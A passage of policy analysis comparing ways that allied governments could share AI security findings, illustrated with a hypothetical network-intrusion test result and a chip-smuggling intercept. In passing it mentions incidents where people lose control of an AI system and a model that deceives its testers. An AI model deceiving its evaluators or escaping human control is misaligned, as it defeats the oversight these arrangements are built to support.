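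Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but the US government and Google did not. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which might hold benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

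The signatories were much vaguer about the findings they would not publish. They recognised "the value of" sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not say who decides that a finding is sensitive. If each developer decides for itself, the repository could fill up with flattering results. Developers promised to disclose capabilities and known risks, but agreed to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already refuses a particular tester could probably keep refusing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, which is a fair description of its enforcement. Still, two of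 the companies with the most important findings have now publicly accepted that they should disclose known risks, and an ally can remind them of that.

### Two cases for any standing arrangement

None of this is a standing arrangement, under which allies would know in advance what they will receive and from whom. Governments could set one up in several ways, and two cases help show how each would work.

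In one hypothetical case, an NSA tester finds that a borrowed, unreleased model can take over a hardened network. In the other, an Australian agency intercepts a message showing that a broker will move 60 AI servers out of a Malaysian data centre in ten days and send them to China. An American company made the servers and knows their serial numbers. Only Malaysian customs can stop the lorries, and Malaysia belongs to none of the groups below.

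### National control with case-by-case release

Under national control, each government decides which ally may see each secret, as most do now. The White House has applied this approach to models as well as documents. In September, it wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

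Supporters of early American review and case-by-case release have reasonable arguments. American law governs these companies, and American voters will blame their own government if a model causes a disaster. An early review gives officials time to fix weaknesses in their own networks before many foreigners learn of them. Case-by-case release also lets officials share more with a trusted ally without promising the same to everyone, and it can start without a treaty.

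The US can withdraw permission as quickly as it grants it, which is a problem for allies. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request that developers not give AISI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch a month later, which fits the report. The original request may help explain why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic has not confirmed this and the request may have come later.

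In the network case, the NSA would send Britain a sanitised version when it was ready, and the developer could strike out details of the model. If the American review took the full 30 days the voluntary framework allows, British testers would start at about the same time as the developer's first commercial partners. The delay would be hard to justify on practical grounds, because AISI needed only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

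National control works better for the chips. Australia made the intercept, so it decides what to share. It can give Malaysian customs a location and a date before the lorries leave, without revealing the source. To identify the servers by serial number, though, Australia needs the American seller's help and may have to request it through the US government. If American investigators are already watching the broker and want to keep watching, they may ask Australia to let the shipment go.

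### A Five Eyes cell

A Five Eyes cell would be a permanent office where cleared testers from the five countries examined a model together. It would avoid most arguments about disclosure. If British and American testers ran a test together, under an agreement to own the results jointly, both governments would have the evidence from the first day and nobody would have to approve its release.

Supporters would add that the five already have compatible vetting, secure lines and working habits that a new group would need years to build. The United States would gain the use of AISI's British testers, and an American official might prefer that they work in a shared office rather than publish on their own timetable.

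The cell would need common markings mainly for company secrets and export-controlled technology, where the gaps are, because American officials can already mark a classified report for release to all five countries. A better label would show on the same page who may read a result, whether the developer has consented and which export licence covers it.

Export law would be the first practical obstacle. The deemed export rule would apply to the cell's foreign testers, so the cell would need a standing licence or an exemption. AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States on submarines and other military technology, provides a precedent. In 2024 the State Department exempted much of the defence trade among the three countries from individual licences. Canada has an older exemption, but New Zealand would need a new one. The cell would also need a promise that the Commerce Department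 would not interrupt a test with another letter like the one in June.

In the network case, all five countries' testers would watch the model break in, and their governments could warn their own administrators within days. The cell could not use the malicious code from a European service without that service's permission, and if the service agreed, it would have helped with a test whose results it had no right to see. The European government might reasonably ask for the results in return.

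Before the test, the developer would have to agree that the results could go to five governments. Some companies might prefer this to five separate requests, but others would worry that a small team of foreign officials would know the release date of their next model.

The cell would add less in the chip case. The Australian intercept would normally reach Washington through the signals partnership anyway, and none of the five can open a crate in Malaysia. The cell could agree in advance on a short form of tip, containing a place, a date and perhaps a serial number, that any member could send to a foreign customs service without further permission. It would help to include export licensing officials, who can ask the seller for its records, because an office staffed only by hackers and codebreakers would probably not follow up on the intercept.

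The cell also excludes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, on which the chip supply depends. A member could still lose its place for unrelated political reasons, a step Washington reportedly threatened to take against Canada.

### A wider network with a classified channel

People who want to build on the institutes' network, by contrast, see a model that breaks into hospital computers or deceives its testers as mainly a safety problem, to be handled like a faulty aircraft part. Civilian testers can speak openly to hospitals, manufacturers and university researchers, which intelligence officers rarely can. A result is also more convincing when separate teams in London, Tokyo and Seoul have each reproduced it. Under this design, the institutes would publish most of their work, perhaps in the Paris repository, and send only the dangerous details through a new classified channel.

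Setting up a channel for classified information is the hard part. Governments usually exchange secrets under bilateral agreements, and the network's ten members form 45 pairs, compared with 10 among the Five Eyes. These agreements can also be fragile. Japan and South Korea signed one in 2016, but South Korea announced in 2019 that it would end the agreement during a quarrel over trade and wartime labour, then reversed its decision hours before the agreement expired. A single agreement for the whole network, with inspections like those NATO uses for atomic information, would avoid 45 separate negotiations, but all ten members would have to accept the same vetting.

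Adding members also creates more places where a secret can leak. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given file within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with five members and 18 per cent with ten. Supporters can reply that many cyber findings are nearly worthless after a year, and that the channel could carry a description of the danger without working attack code. Neither reply is good enough for a biological virus recipe, which the institutes should probably keep out of the channel altogether.

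The institutes' network would not receive the NSA's test, because the NSA is not one of the institutes and the test used a copy of a government system. CAISI would have to repeat the work on a neutral system that everyone could study. AISI's Zero Energy would be a natural choice, if SpecterOps and the NCSC allowed it. Other institutes might receive a confirmed result in a few weeks, and could then advise their own hospitals without asking an intelligence agency to rewrite anything.

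Developers would hesitate to work with a network that included the European Union. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, so a company that provided its model for safety testing could be giving evidence to its regulator. Members could promise to use what they receive only for safety work, a normal term in security agreements, but the Commission would find it awkward to know about a violation and do nothing. Without such a promise, a careful lawyer would advise the developer to show the network very little.

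The network includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, which all matter to the chip trade, but their member institutes test models rather than inspect cargo. An Australian tester who happened to hear about the 60 servers could only pass the news to Australian customs. To share information about chips, governments would need a parallel group of customs and licensing officials, which Malaysia could be invited to join without seeing any model evaluations.

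### A middle-power arrangement

The argument for excluding the United States is reliability. A partnership without it would have less information, but the US government could not cut that partnership off with a single letter, as it cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June.

British ministers have moved cautiously in this direction. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Claude Mythos, but insisted this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. The Oxford researchers want Britain to go further and build frontier systems with such countries.

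Such a group could do useful work without American permission. It could test any model that people can download and any closed model sold in its members' countries. It could also test unreleased models from its members' own developers, such as the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere, both of which signed the Paris Declaration. Members could split the cost, since few of them could afford an institute as large as AISI.

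It would work poorly in the network case. The members would have no right to the American test, and might first learn what the model could do when the developer released it. If the developer kept the model private, members might have to wait four to seven months for a downloadable model to catch up on cyber tasks. The developer could tell them sooner, and OpenAI and Anthropic might feel some obligation to do so after Paris. But the US government could use export controls to stop the companies from lending the model itself.

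Britain, Canada and Australia would also be constrained because much of what they know about AI comes from the United States, and the third-party rule bars them from sharing it without American consent. British officials, for example, would have to keep American findings separate from the group's work. If the group were discussing whether to warn hospitals, a British official might know the answer from those findings but be unable to share it.

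The same rule affects the chip case. Australia could share the intercept with the group if it had used only its own equipment and staff, but it might need Washington's approval if an American station or analyst had helped. Malaysia might still be more willing to work with the group than with the United States, which has just tightened its chip rules there, though this is a guess about Malaysian politics. The group would also have to persuade an American seller to hand over serial numbers.

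Members with a place in the chip supply chain have some bargaining power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that allies could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia in a project without the United States. Threatening to do this might persuade Washington to include them. Belfield called such a project very much a second-best, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against China. That dependence would make the threat too dangerous to carry out, so it would probably not sway Washington for long.

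### A joint American and allied project

Under Belfield's preferred plan, the United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for a shared computing centre and train frontier models there, so they would create the secrets jointly. They would start with a pilot project and, if it worked, gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest AI chips only to the joint project for a set period.

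He compares this with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with a private contractor and several allies. Countries that paid more got better access to the technology and earlier delivery. He admits that the aircraft became notorious for delays and overspending. He ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, but the one for feasibility is candid and hard to dispute.

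Allies would need to learn about capabilities to do the work. Partners would know when a training run was starting, how much computing power it would use and what data went into it, and they would see risk assessments before and after the run. Belfield expects the companies to join willingly only if they can profit. He thinks nationalisation is very unlikely because buying the companies at market value could cost trillions of dollars.

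However, he also expects the US government to make the decisions and notify or consult the allies. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. Allies could object or leave, but a country that left would probably have to abandon much of what it had paid for. Britain's experience is discouraging, because it was a wartime partner in the atomic bomb project under the Quebec Agreement but lost access once the project had succeeded.

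In the network case, if the model was one of the project's own, partners would hear about its abilities during training, perhaps months before release. Findings about other companies' models would stay under the old rules until those companies joined. The NSA could also keep secret how the model had performed against American government networks.

Belfield proposes a separate agreement for chips, under which participating states would register each advanced chip, record every change of owner and carry out random audits. Auditors might notice that the 60 servers were missing, though perhaps only after they had reached China. Participating states could also refuse to sell chips to an unregulated "compute haven". That threat would give Malaysia a strong reason to police its data centres, but its customs officers might resent it and be slower to answer the next Australian call.

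Belfield's plan depends on his stated assumption that frontier models will need ever larger and costlier clusters. He writes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need. Companies have also kept raising the money themselves, so they do not yet have the most urgent reason to accept partners.

### The designs compared

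The times below are rough estimates for the two invented cases, and they assume that the companies cooperate.

| Design | Who learns | How fast | Who can veto | Who is left out | What the company must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National control | Allies chosen by the government that holds the secret | Network: one to four weeks. Chips: days | That government, and the developer for details of its model | Any ally the government does not choose | American review first, then release of details case by case |
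| Five Eyes cell | Testers and officials in five countries | Network: the same day for testers, days for others. Chips: hours within the group, days for Malaysia | The developer before the test, Washington through export controls, and each member over its own secrets | Most of Europe and the chipmaking allies | Foreign testers on its model, and results for all five governments |
| Civilian network with a classified channel | Institutes of the ten members | Network: several weeks. Chips: no useful route without customs officials | The developer, and each member over its own findings | Countries without an institute in the network | Results for ten members, including the EU, which regulates it |
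| Middle-power arrangement | Members other than the United States | Network: on release, or four to seven months later. Chips: days, if a member owns the intercept | Each member over its own secrets, and Washington over anything American | The United States, and with it most early findings | Nothing for released models, direct access for unreleased ones |
| Joint American and allied project | Paying partners, some sooner than others | Network: during training. Chips: at the next audit | The US government | Allies that do not pay, and companies that stay outside | Training inside the project in return for a share of the profits |

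Governments can join more than one group. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and the institutes' network, signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, and is one of the middle powers Kendall named. But each group would have its own rules on who may see what. If a Canadian tester in the Five Eyes cell saw a model break into a network, the tester could not mention it to French colleagues at a meeting of the institutes unless the cell and the developer had already agreed on what the French could hear.
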